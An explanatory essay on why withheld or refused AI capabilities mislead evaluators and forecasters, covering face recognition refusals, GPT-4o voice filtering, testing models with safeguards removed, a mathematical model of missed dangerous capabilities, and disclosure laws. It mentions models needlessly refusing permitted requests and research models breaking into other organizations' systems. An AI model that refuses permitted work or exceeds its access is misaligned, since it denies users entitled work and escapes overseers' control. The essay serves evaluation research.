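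Be My Eyes attributed the change to privacy concerns in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) and said it shared its users' frustration. The company stressed that users were asking for basic descriptions, not names, and warned that the app might refuse some photos of people altogether. Someone who joined the trial that month could easily have concluded that the AI couldn't describe faces, although earlier testers had seen it do so. OpenAI said it was working on a way to describe people without identifying them.

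Outside researchers later measured the ability that the refusals had hidden. In *How Good is ChatGPT at Face Biometrics?* (2024), DeAndres-Tame, Tolosana and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether pairs of photos showed the same person. It first replied that it was "unable" to perform face recognition, but it did answer in the experiments that followed. The team compared its accuracy with that of AdaFace, a specialist face recognition system.

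| Photos | ChatGPT, one pair at a time | ChatGPT, 12 pairs in one image | AdaFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good-quality portraits | 93.5% | 74.6% | 96.8% |
| Outdoor camera about 50 meters away | 79.2% | 69.8% | 98.8% |
| Tiny, very blurry faces | 72.5% | 61.1% | 87.5% |
| Average over seven collections | 80.2% | 66.2% | 95.8% |

ChatGPT scored within a few points of the specialist system on good portraits, even though it had said it could not do the task. It did much worse on difficult photos. Putting 12 pairs in one image to save money lowered its score by 14 points on average, so an evaluator who had tried only this cheaper method would have badly underestimated its ability.

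The researchers had also hoped to test Google's chatbot Bard, but it answered every photo of a face with "Sorry, I can't help with images of people yet." They left Bard out because it made no attempts they could score. The word "yet" is as consistent with a deliberate restriction as with an unfinished feature.

In *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's later GPT-4o 200 pairs of photos, half of which AdaFace had misjudged. When they asked a neutral question, GPT-4o got all 200 right. When they included AdaFace's verdict in the question and asked for an explanation, it got only 116 right, mostly because it justified AdaFace's wrong verdicts. The wording of a question can therefore hide an ability even when the model doesn't refuse.

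The perfect score may overstate GPT-4o's ability, because the test was small and the photos came from a well-known public collection that GPT-4o may have seen in training. On the larger collections, Sony and colleagues found that specialist systems did far better than general models. In one test that allowed only one false match in 10,000, the specialist system AdaFace recognized 99 percent of the true matches, and the best general model in that test recognized 50 percent. Matching two photos is also easier than naming a stranger.

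General models show similarly mixed ability at recognizing people by other parts of the body. *ChatGPT Meets Iris Biometrics* (2024) reports that ChatGPT at first did not process requests to compare irises, but later compared them with "notable accuracy." In *Balancing Foundation Models and Trait-Specific Learning for Forehead-Crease Recognition* (2026), GPT-4o was the best of the general models at matching people by the lines on their foreheads, but its error rate was 18 percent at the setting where false matches and missed matches were equally common. That is far too high for a security check.

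### Voices that GPT-4o copied by accident

GPT-4o can take in speech and reply in speech without converting either to text. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that, in rare cases during testing, the model imitated a user's voice without being asked.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o to use only its preset voices and added a filter that checks the speech as the model produces it. The filter cuts off the reply if the voice does not match the chosen preset. In internal tests, it caught every meaningful deviation, and about 4 or 5 percent of its alarms were false. OpenAI still listed accidental voice imitation as a weakness of the model, so the filter hid the ability but did not remove it.

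OpenAI also trained GPT-4o not to identify people by their voices. It could still name the source of a famous quotation, such as Abraham Lincoln for "four score and seven years ago," no matter who said it aloud. Between an early version and release, the share of forbidden requests it refused rose from 83 to 98 percent, and the share of permitted requests it handled correctly rose from 70 to 83 percent. Some of the remaining failures on permitted requests were needless refusals.

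None of these figures measures how often GPT-4o would have named the right speaker if it had answered. The refusal rate could have been 98 percent whether the model could recognize thousands of celebrities or almost nobody.

### Guessing who wrote a text

Training can also obscure an ability that nobody set out to block. A *base model* has been pretrained but not trained further as a chatbot, so it continues whatever text it receives. According to accounts that circulated among AI researchers, GPT-4's base model could guess who its users were. When the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler tried it as a writing assistant, it repeatedly identified him as the author of his text. A programmer gave it two draft paragraphs of a blog post, and after about two rounds it produced a link to her drafts that included her name.

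Chat versions seldom guess who wrote a text. A likely reason is their training. A base model predicts how a text will continue, and knowing the author helps with that prediction. But developers train chatbots to act as assistants and avoid making things up, which also discourages bold guesses from slight evidence.

These anecdotes can't show how reliable the ability was, because nobody counted how often the base model guessed wrong. They do show a weakness in ordinary testing. Evaluators usually give a chat model a fixed list of tasks, which is unlikely to include guessing who wrote the question.

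### How evaluators test for blocked abilities

The most direct solution is to test a version without the safeguards. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements between the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently gave it models with "reduced or removed safeguards" so it could assess national security risks. Independent evaluators sometimes get similar access, as METR did when it tested Mythos 5.

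Evaluators who have only the public version can still count refusals separately from failures. Suppose a model gets 45 of 100 questions right, gets 15 wrong and refuses 40. It scores 45 percent if refusals count as failures and 75 percent if they are left out. If it had answered every question, it could have scored anywhere from 45 to 85 percent. Reporting that range is more honest than choosing one figure, especially since the refused questions may be harder than the rest.

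Allowing a model several attempts also helps. A model that succeeds 20 percent of the time has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and someone trying to break into a computer may need only one success. Tools can matter as much. Anthropic let its models keep notes in files while they played the card game *Slay the Spire*, and the notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. A test without notes would have understated the abilities of both models, especially Fable 5.

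Even a careful test may miss some abilities, so evaluators should report the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. METR did this for OpenAI's reasoning model o1, expecting its results to be underestimates because it had limited computing time and little opportunity to build better tools for the model.

### How often a test misses a dangerous ability

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a simple mathematical model in which test results give a lower bound on an AI system's dangerous abilities. They place these abilities on a single scale and assume that a system always fails tests above its true level. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which the system passes a test, so it can fall below the true level but never exceed it.

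Let D be the level at which evaluators want to raise the alarm, and let s(u) be the sensitivity of the tests at level u, or how readily they detect an ability that is present. If the system's true level is above D, the chance that the evaluators' estimate stays below D is

$$P(\text{missed}) = \exp\left(-\int_{D}^{y} s(u)\,du\right)$$

If the sensitivity is constant, this is e^(−s(y − D)). The chance of a miss shrinks as the tests get better. It also shrinks as the system moves further past the threshold, because more of the tests can then detect it.

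The examples below use a scale from 0 to 10 and a system that has reached 10. The sensitivities reproduce Bova and colleagues' results of just under 10 percent, 40 percent and over 80 percent.

| Danger threshold | Sensitivity of the tests | Chance of missing it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 throughout | 8% |
| 5 | 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.1 above the threshold | 82% |

In the last two rows, the evaluators have few good tests for the most dangerous abilities. That is a realistic worry, since such tests are hard to build and developers have commercial reasons to keep testing short.

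Safeguards can have the same effect as poor tests. Suppose an evaluator has excellent tests, with a sensitivity of 2 throughout, and the threshold is 5. The chance of a miss is then about 0.005 percent. If the product refuses 98 percent of the tests and the sensitivity falls in proportion, to 0.04, the chance of a miss rises to 82 percent.

Bova and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration and did not fit them to real tests, so 40 percent is not an estimate of how often evaluators actually miss dangers. They acknowledge that the sensitivity of real tests is hard to estimate. They also assume that tests give no false alarms, but a real test can overstate an ability, for instance if the answers were in the AI's training data, and its result is then not a true lower bound.

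### Whether to test the product or the model underneath

Testing the version without safeguards exaggerates the danger if the question is what people can do with the product today, because customers can't use that version. To answer that question, an evaluator should test the product as sold, with every filter on, and count a refusal as a failure. Fable 5's score of zero on Anthropic's hacking tests is a reasonable answer for someone who doesn't try to evade the filters.

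A released product's refusals are a poor guide to what AI can do, which is what forecasters usually need to know. The developer's policy can change much faster than the technology. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic said it hoped to narrow the model's filters as soon as possible, and it planned to give some biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry filters. A competitor may also release a similar model with weaker safeguards.

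The opposite mistake is to claim that anyone with a subscription can get the results that the unrestricted version achieved in testing. Evaluators can avoid both mistakes by testing both versions and labeling each score with the version tested. Bova and colleagues warn that reporting only the risks measured with safeguards in place can make developers overconfident, particularly while the safeguards are new.

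Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, offer another reason to give evaluators more access than the public has. If evaluators can retrain a model that has had no safety training and still can't get it to do something harmful, a criminal with only monitored access to the finished product will probably fail too. The argument is weaker for harm that an AI system might cause by acting on its own, because evaluators would need to find nearly the full extent of the model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart think it is unclear how anyone could show they had done so.

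## Products that are missing for reasons other than restraint

Anyone who corrects for restraint also has to recognize the products that are missing because nobody can yet make them work well enough or cheaply enough.

### Driverless taxis

In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road the following year. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had planned to open a service in San Francisco by the end of 2019, but postponed it that July. At the end of 2020 the public could still hail a car with nobody at the wheel in hardly any places. The best known was some suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, where Waymo, Google's sister company, had opened its driverless service to the public that October.

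Someone who concluded in 2020 that AI could not yet drive a taxi around most cities would have been right. The developers had spent billions of dollars, publicly promised launch dates and badly wanted to be first, so a company with a working system would very probably have launched it. The law doesn't explain the delay either, since Waymo's rivals did not open driverless services even in Arizona, which had explicitly allowed cars with nobody inside since March 2018.

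Fear of scandal played a part in holding back self-driving cars, especially after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. But the companies were afraid of what their cars might actually do, which is different from withholding a working system because people would dislike it.

Demonstrations had made the cars look closer to ready than they were. A car that makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles on average will complete 99.9 percent of ten-mile demonstrations without making one. A fleet of 1,000 such cars, each driving 200 miles a day, will make about 20 dangerous mistakes a day. A passenger on a single demonstration ride can't tell this car from one that is a hundred times safer.

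In 2026 Waymo's cars carried paying passengers without a driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta, Miami and other American cities. The Chinese company Baidu ran driverless taxis in Wuhan and several other cities. Most towns in the world still had none. A company has to map a new city, get permission and buy cars before it can open there, so the absence of driverless taxis from a town showed little about whether AI could drive, and less than it had in 2020.

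### People behind the product

A product can also be released before AI can do all of the work. Google's Duplex phones restaurants and books tables in a natural-sounding voice. Engadget's *Many Google Duplex calls are from real people instead of AI* (2019) reports that, according to Google, a person in a call center started about 25 percent of the calls. Software started the rest, and people had to step in on about 15 percent of those, so the software handled about 64 percent of all calls alone (0.75 × 0.85).

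The New York Times, which got these figures from Google, also tried the service, and people completed three of its four successful bookings. Four bookings are too few to contradict Google's figures. If people took part in 36 percent of calls, they would be involved in at least three out of four bookings about 14 percent of the time.

Google replied that some of the human help was deliberate. According to Android Authority (2019), the software passed a task to a person if it flagged a problem with the task. That explains some of the calls, but not all. Engadget reports that in one of the newspaper's tests, Duplex seems to have missed cues that a table was available.

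Google's *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier*, a post from the COVID-19 pandemic, says that 99 percent of Duplex calls were entirely automated. That is a large improvement, but by then Duplex was also phoning businesses to ask about their opening hours, which is easier than negotiating a table. Since its launch it had completed more than a million bookings and made more than 3 million updates to business listings. If opening-hours calls made up three quarters of the total and Duplex handled all of them alone, it would have handled 96 percent of the booking calls alone.

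Amazon's Just Walk Out shops let customers pick up goods and leave without paying at a till. Amazon uses cameras and shelf sensors to work out what each person took, and charges them afterward. In April 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that about 1,000 people in India helped check the purchases. In 2022 they reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales, compared with Amazon's target of 50.

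Amazon disputed this account. It said the workers mainly labeled video to train the system, and confirmed purchases only in a small minority of visits, when the software was unsure. A worker can review a sale that the software got right, so a review rate of 70 percent doesn't mean the software failed 70 percent of the time. But if the target was 50 reviews per 1,000 sales, Amazon presumably thought its workers were reviewing too many. That month, it removed the system from its large American grocery stores but kept selling it to other retailers.

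Anyone who judged AI by the availability of either product would have overestimated it, because people were doing part of the work. For any such service, it helps to know what share of jobs the software finishes without human help and whether that share is rising.

### Solving puzzles for $4,560 each

Sometimes AI can do a task reliably enough, but at a price nobody would pay. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of colored-grid puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy, but language models did badly on them for years. GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024.

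That December, OpenAI let the nonprofit organization that runs the test try a preview of its reasoning model o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the results on 100 puzzles that OpenAI had not seen:

| Setting | Attempts per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less computing | 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| More computing | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

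ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle, so even the cheaper setting cost five times as much as a person, and the expensive one cost about 900 times as much.

OpenAI never sold the preview, so it had no listed price, and ARC Prize had to estimate its cost from the price of whichever product seemed most similar. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that the first estimate for the expensive setting was about $3,000 per puzzle, and that ARC Prize later raised it to perhaps $30,000. The current estimate, from December 2025, uses the price of a later product, o3-pro, which is $80 per million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). The model used 5.7 billion tokens on the 100 puzzles, which comes to $456,000 in total.

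The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the one it had previewed four months earlier, and it used less computing power. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) found that the released model scored 41 percent on its low setting and 53 percent on medium. On high, it often failed to return an answer. Someone who tested the product that spring would have concluded that AI could solve about half of the ARC-AGI puzzles, although the preview had already solved seven eighths of them.

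The preview had the capability, since it could solve the puzzles when set up competently. OpenAI may have had several reasons for selling something else, but cost alone was enough, because few customers would have paid $4,560 for an answer worth $5. Neither law nor public fear prevented OpenAI from selling the preview.

Cost is a temporary obstacle when prices are falling this fast. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026) reports that the Chinese model scored 89.0 percent at $0.02 per puzzle on its release on July 31, 2026. The price of roughly the same score had fallen by a factor of 228,000 in just over 19 months, halving about every 33 days. At a steady pace, it would have dropped in late 2025 below the $5 that people charged. Part of the fall may have come from developers training on similar puzzles, since the test has been public for years. By November 2026, several models scored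 98.5 percent (ARC Prize's *Results*).

A forecaster who thinks a product is missing because of its cost should find out what that cost is and how quickly it is falling. The forecaster can then estimate roughly when the product will appear, which is usually impossible when a company is holding a product back for fear of scandal.

### The software that did not appear

People also infer what AI can do from missing output. Mike Judge, for example, asked where the flood of low-quality software was. Restraint can't explain that absence, because anyone could buy AI coding tools in 2025.

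In *Where's the Shovelware?*, Judge (2025) says he began to doubt AI tools after reading a study by METR. The developers in that study thought AI had made them 20 percent faster, but it had made them 19 percent slower. Judge then timed his own work with and without AI, and AI appeared to slow him down by a median of 21 percent. The difference was not statistically significant, and he calculated that he would need four more months of data to tell whether AI slowed him down or sped him up. But he pointed out that if AI had doubled his speed, the effect would already have been obvious.

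Judge collected charts of domain registrations and of new releases on app stores and game platforms, according to a summary of Intelligencer's *The AI-Powered Hacking Spree Is Here*. He called the charts "flat at best" and wrote that a reader could not tell from them when AI coding tools had become popular. He concluded that nobody was shipping more than before.

Searls, who had objected that the charts ended too early, also thought they measured the wrong thing, because total output could stay flat while a few skilled developers became much faster. He had just built a small program in about three hours at the screen, and estimated that it would have taken him weeks by hand. Adoption was also uneven. A manager told him that one team had an unlimited budget for Anthropic's models, but none of its developers had used the account in August.

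Another reply was that writing code is rarely what delays software. In *Why aren't you using AI to get rich?*, marco quotes a developer whose manager had told him that AI should make him ten times more productive. The developer had just spent four hours in meetings finding out that his team was planning to build the wrong thing.

Many new products began to appear within months. Santo found Judge's question compelling in September 2025, but by February *The shovelware cometh* (Santo, 2026) was reporting Pete Goldsmith's count of "Show HN" posts, in which people present their own projects on the technology forum Hacker News. The monthly number had more than doubled in a year. The surge in Apple's store also continued, with about 560,000 new apps in the first half of 2026 (TweakTown, 2026).

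### Why more code does not mean as much more software

The best evidence on what happens between writing code and releasing it comes from Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They had data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, including when those developers used AI. They matched developers who started using an AI tool with similar developers, and compared the two groups before and after that start.

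The effect on commits, which are saved changes to a program, depended on the kind of tool. Tools that suggest the next few words or lines raised commits by 40 percent. Adding agents that write code while the developer directs them brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent. The gains shrank at each later stage:

| What the researchers counted | Increase with AI |
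|---|---|
| Lines of code | 741% |
| Commits | 180% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for others to approve) | 65% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

The figures for projects and releases come from MIT Sloan. Those for lines of code and pull requests come from LeadDev, which gives 20 percent for releases. By either source's figure for releases, developers who wrote far more code released only somewhat more software.

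Demirer and colleagues explain this by saying that AI speeds up some of the work and people still have to do the rest. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and 0.25 is low. The economists' standard formula shows what it implies. Let A be the amount of work that AI does and H the amount that people do, both starting at 1. If the two matter equally, which is an assumption made here only for simplicity, then output is

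$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25, and 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. If people do no more work than before, doubling A raises output by 21 percent, and increasing A by 180 percent raises output by 24 percent. Even unlimited AI work would raise output by only 26 percent, because the human part would then limit output.

This helps explain Judge's flat charts. If AI doubled the amount of code its users wrote, and a quarter of developers used it, total releases would rise by about 5 percent on the same assumptions. That would be easy to miss in a chart of new apps, especially after years of falling submissions to Apple's store. The charts were good evidence against some managers' expectation of ten times as many finished products, but weak evidence that the tools could not write code.

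Code can fail to become a product that people use for several reasons. The company has to review it, and then the app store does. AI has increased the load on the stores' reviewers, and 9to5Mac reports that Apple was turning to AI to keep up. Customers then have to find the app in the store. MacStories reports that finding good apps there has gone "from bad to worse" and that downloads are barely growing.

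Customers also have to want a product. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage. Their paper came out in May 2026, so the surge in Apple's store that year may have made the increase in apps look less moderate, but people don't have more time to use them.

Some new software never reaches an app store. Platformer's *Vibe coding has escaped the terminal* describes how its writer used AI to build a website, a journaling companion and a set of tools for preparing daily briefings. The website replaced one he had been paying Squarespace to host. None of this would appear in a count of new apps, and a cancelled subscription could even make the software business look smaller.

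### Whether a newcomer would profit

To distinguish these causes from restraint, a forecaster can ask whether a newcomer with the necessary technology, no well-known brand to protect and a base in a country where the product is legal would make money selling it. If so, the forecaster can then look at whether anyone has tried and what the attempt looked like.

If a newcomer succeeds with a product that large companies haven't released, as Clearview AI did with face search, the large companies were probably holding back. If newcomers try and their products keep failing in public, the technology is probably not ready. If the products work but lose money on every sale, the obstacle is cost, and if nobody wants them, it is demand. If a product could make plenty of money but nobody has tried to build it, a law or a shortage may be stopping newcomers too, or the capability may not exist.

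| Product | Would a newcomer have profited? | What attempts looked like | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in most cities, 2020 | Yes, if the cars drove safely | Postponed launches, one small public service | Reliability |
| Phone bookings without human help, 2019 | Probably | People took part in about 36 percent of Google's calls | Reliability |
| Shops without tills, 2022 | Only with few human reviewers | Workers reviewed about 70 percent of sales, by a figure Amazon disputes | Reliability and cost |
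| ARC puzzles at 87.5 percent, December 2024 | No | Right answers at about 900 times the human price | Cost |
| A flood of new software, mid-2025 | Seldom | Working programs, but few of them reached customers | New tools, review, distribution and demand |

The example of one newcomer makes the last row easier to judge. Marco Pérez, a software engineer in Chicago, had never made a mobile app before he tried AI tools. According to The Star's *'Vibecoded' apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026), he spent seven weeks on a news app that made a profit of about $500 from 1,300 downloads. His next app, which turns photos into digital postage stamps, took him about a week and made about $3,000 from 20,000 downloads.

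The tools clearly worked for Pérez and he got faster. But $3,500 for eight weeks is about $440 a week, which is very little for a software engineer in Chicago unless he was working part-time. He is also one of the successes, since newspapers are less likely to write about apps that nobody downloaded. If this is what success usually looks like, many people who could release an app will reasonably decide not to, and the absence of their apps won't be evidence about what AI can do.

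A start-up can fail because it runs out of money or has bad managers, so a single failure is weak evidence about the technology. Several failures for the same technical reason are much stronger evidence. The technology's age also matters, because products take time to build. In September 2025, by Searls's reckoning, coding agents had been useful for only about four months, and an app like Pérez's first one took almost two months.

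The test works best when newcomers can afford to build the product, as they could with face search. Few start-ups can afford to train the largest models, so for those models the useful comparison is with the few rivals that can. Their releases can also help show whether a company was only seeking publicity when it called a model too dangerous to sell. If a rival soon sells an equally good model, at least the claimed ability was real.

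## How to correct a forecast for withheld capabilities

Someone who knows that companies withhold capabilities still has to turn that knowledge into a number. Six steps will do it:

1. Decide whether the forecast is about ability, availability or use. Ability means that some developer has a system that can do the task. Availability means that the public can get one. Use means that people actually do the task with it.
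2. List the developers who could have the capability, including small companies and companies abroad.
3. Estimate each developer's release probability, r, and the probability, q, that a common restraint is holding several of them back.
4. Look for other signs of the capability, such as test results, leaks and official filings.
5. Update the prior odds, using both the missing product and the other signs.
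6. If the forecast is about availability or use, add the expected delay before somebody releases the capability.

The order matters. A forecaster who reads an exciting leak before estimating r and q may choose whatever values make the leak believable.

### What the question asks

The organizer of a forecasting contest needs a public fact to settle each question, and a withheld capability may not produce one. The answers to many questions that seem to be about what AI can do therefore depend partly on what companies announce.

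In a survey by the AI Digest, 421 people forecast what AI would achieve by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later compared their answers with the results. One question asked for the top score on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions. The best score at the time was 35 percent, the median forecast was 62 percent, and the result was 82 percent. Based on the few dozen explanations that forecasters gave, Epoch AI guesses that some had not extrapolated the trend and that many had corrected too much for withholding, because they overrated companies' reluctance to publish an alarming score.

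The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' risks. Forecasters gave a 30 percent chance that it would raise the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and it did. A similar question about persuasion was never resolved because OpenAI removed that category from its safety framework in April 2025, so we can't tell from it whether models became much more persuasive that year.

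Even a plain test score depends on which models get tested. The median forecast for RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine learning problems, was 1.1, very close to the actual result of 1.13. But that result came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if somebody had tested them.

An organizer who wants to ask whether a capability exists can leave time for it to become public, for example by asking, "Will it be known by the end of 2028 that some developer had this capability by the end of 2026?" The public learned of Facebook's face recognition app at least three years after engineers built it, and of OpenAI's Voice Engine more than a year after.

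### Forecasts of when open models would match Mythos

In April 2026 the forecasting group Sentinel asked its forecasters when an open-source AI would match the capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos. Their average date was December 15, 2026, with a 90 percent range from May 17, 2026 to May 29, 2028. Sentinel later gave a 73 percent chance that a Chinese model would reach the level of Claude Fable, defined as at least 160 points on Epoch AI's general index, by March 2027.

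A reader asked whether the forecasters had pushed their estimate back, but they probably hadn't. The first forecast gives the date by which they thought the event was about as likely as not, and the second gives the probability for a later date. To compare them, we can fit a log-normal curve, a lopsided bell curve often used for waiting times, to the first forecast. A curve that starts in mid-April and passes through that forecast's median and upper limit gives a 65 to 70 percent chance by March 2027.

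The two questions could still have different answers, because a Chinese company could reach 160 points and keep the model closed, or an American company could release an open model with that score. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes hypothetical scenarios in which the Chinese government licenses the strongest models, or companies share them only with ministries and a few large firms before release. Chinese developers would then have the capability, but the public might not be able to download the models. The answer to the April question therefore depended partly on Chinese policy.

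It also did not define "Mythos-level," so its outcome depends on the measure:

- In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was comparable to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but behind Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models.
- By September, GLM-5.3 was about as good as Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks, but 5 points behind on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.
- On November 4, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. By Raschka's calculation, no public closed model had matched its score before September, so it was ahead of Fable 5, released in June.

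Someone who takes Fable 5 as the measure of general ability would date the event to November 4, about six weeks before Sentinel's date. Someone who cares about hacking could date it to September or say that GLM-5.3 fell short. Sentinel did well on any of these readings, but the question is too vague to say exactly how well. The second forecast runs until March 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results make a "yes" likely, although they come from a different index than the one Sentinel named.

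Dborin's *Prediction* made a more demanding forecast, that an open model at the frontier would come out on December 3, 2026. It based the date on how long open models had taken to reach the scores of closed ones. On that day, Raschka's calculation, which also used Artificial Analysis's scores, put the best open-weight model 93 days behind. Open models had passed the Mythos generation by then, but closed models had improved too. Forecasting when open models will match the best closed model is different from forecasting when they will match Mythos, because the best closed model changes over time.

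### Estimating r and q from past cases

Past cases give a starting point for r, but they usually record whether *anyone* released a product, whereas r is the chance for one developer. Five or six of the seven withheld models described earlier had a public equivalent within a year, or roughly 80 percent. A forecaster who gave each of five developers an r of 0.8 would make the absence look far too conclusive. If five independent developers together have an 80 percent chance of producing at least one release, each one's r is

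$$r = 1 - (1 - 0.8)^{1/5} \approx 0.28$$

To estimate q, the forecaster can check whether one law covers all the developers and whether they give the same reason for withholding capabilities, and then try both a low and a high value.

### Ranking the other signs

Other signs change the odds by the same rule as a missing product does. A sign is weak evidence if people can easily produce it without the capability.

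| Sign, strongest first | What it shows | How easily someone could fake it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests with access | How often the system succeeds and fails | Hard, though the company may choose which model to share | METR's tests of Mythos 5 |
| Results outsiders can check | That the system succeeded at least once | Very hard, though people may have helped more than the company admits | OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture |
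| Code in shipped apps | That the company built the parts | Hard, and companies rarely want anyone to find it | Meta's NameTag |
| Regulatory filings | What the company told officials | Risky, because false statements can bring penalties | Reports under SB 53 |
| Staff accounts | What insiders believe | Easy for one person, harder for many | Axios's two dozen sources |
| Company claims | What the company wants people to believe | Easy | Moonshot's comparison with Fable 5 |

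The first two rank close together, but an independent tester can also count the failed attempts that a company doesn't have to publish. The ranking assumes that the tester had a version without safeguards.

A company's claims about its model can be flattering and still be informative. Fortune (2026) reports that Moonshot described Kimi K3 as performing "competitively" with Fable 5. K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). A forecaster would have been too generous to read the claim as "equal", but wrong to ignore it, because K3 was close behind.

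A claim is stronger evidence if making it costs the company something. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it also launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). A bluffing company would have had less reason to spend so much, although the initiative also brought publicity.

Leaks fall between staff accounts and company claims. The newsletter Edge Briefing AI reported that the public first heard of Mythos from a leaked draft blog post, which called it "a step change" over Opus 4.6. Anthropic had not meant to publish the draft yet, so it was good evidence that the model existed, but the description was still the company's own publicity.

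Silence from staff is hard to interpret, because they can lose their jobs for speaking. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to California's SB 53 narrowed the group of whistleblowers it protects. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), the law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who knows about a secret model but has a different job may not qualify.

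Signs from the same source count only once. If ten newspapers repeat one leak, a forecaster who multiplies the odds ten times will become almost certain because of a single leak.

### When papers suddenly stop

If a capability disappears from public discussion, that can suggest that people have started keeping it secret. This is a different kind of evidence from a capability never having been public.

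In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and a colleague showed that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. After Germany invaded in 1941, Flerov joined the air force but kept trying to follow research on uranium. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he noticed that foreign journals, which had regularly published articles on the subject before the war, no longer did. He concluded that other countries had made the work secret because they were building an atomic bomb. In 1941 and 1942 he wrote about this to leading scientists, to the official in charge of wartime science and to Stalin.

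His reasoning worked because he knew how physicists normally publish. They often hold back a result until they are sure of it, but that does not stop a whole field from publishing. The physicist Leo Szilard had also been urging colleagues since early 1939 to keep fission results secret, which gave them a common reason to withhold their work.

Flerov could not infer from the missing papers how far anyone had got. Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) says he suspected Germany as well as Britain and the United States, but Germany never came close to a bomb, and the United States did not test one until July 1945. A sudden silence is evidence that people are working on something and think it important, which is weaker than evidence that they can do it.

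The Library's account probably gives Flerov's letter too much credit when it describes Stalin setting up a bomb program promptly afterward. The official in charge of wartime science recalled Flerov's letters as one of the essential factors behind the decision. But according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*, Soviet intelligence had reported the British and American efforts soon after the German invasion. Both the letters and the intelligence reports were available when Stalin approved new work on uranium in September 1942.

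AI laboratories are harder to read this way because even in normal times they no longer publish everything. OpenAI gave the size of GPT-2 when it announced the model in 2019, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out both the model's size and the details of its training. Holz points out in *Who checks what AI can do?* that people outside the laboratories still can't see most results from tests of unreleased models. He adds that when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had broken into other organizations' systems, outsiders had no way to discover or verify what had happened.

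If a lab already withholds much of its work for commercial reasons, one more missing paper means little. It would mean more if the lab stopped publishing on one subject while continuing on others, especially if its rivals stopped at about the same time.

### What disclosure laws reveal about unreleased models

New laws require the largest developers to report on models they use only in-house, but most of that information goes to officials. The table draws on KPMG, Kwon and Casper, and the comparison in *Toward a Federal Framework* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

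| Rules | What the public gets | What officials get | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report on each new model at release | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and serious incidents within 15 days | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same | The same summaries, and serious incidents within 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
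| EU code of practice | A safety framework, possibly shortened | The framework, a detailed report when a model goes on the market, and serious incidents at any stage | August 2025 |

California's public report must cover a model's intended uses and the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The report is useful to a forecaster but comes too late to reveal an unreleased model. A company submits its summaries of internal risk confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and can propose its own schedule instead of reporting every three months. The bill text posted by Sidley also provides for an exemption from the state's public records law.

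New York's law will give officials a little more information. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, an incident report must include whether the incident involved internal use. The amended act published by the New York State Senate also has a section on disclosure by large developers. Kwon and Casper expected New York's registration rule to identify the companies but not the systems they run in-house.

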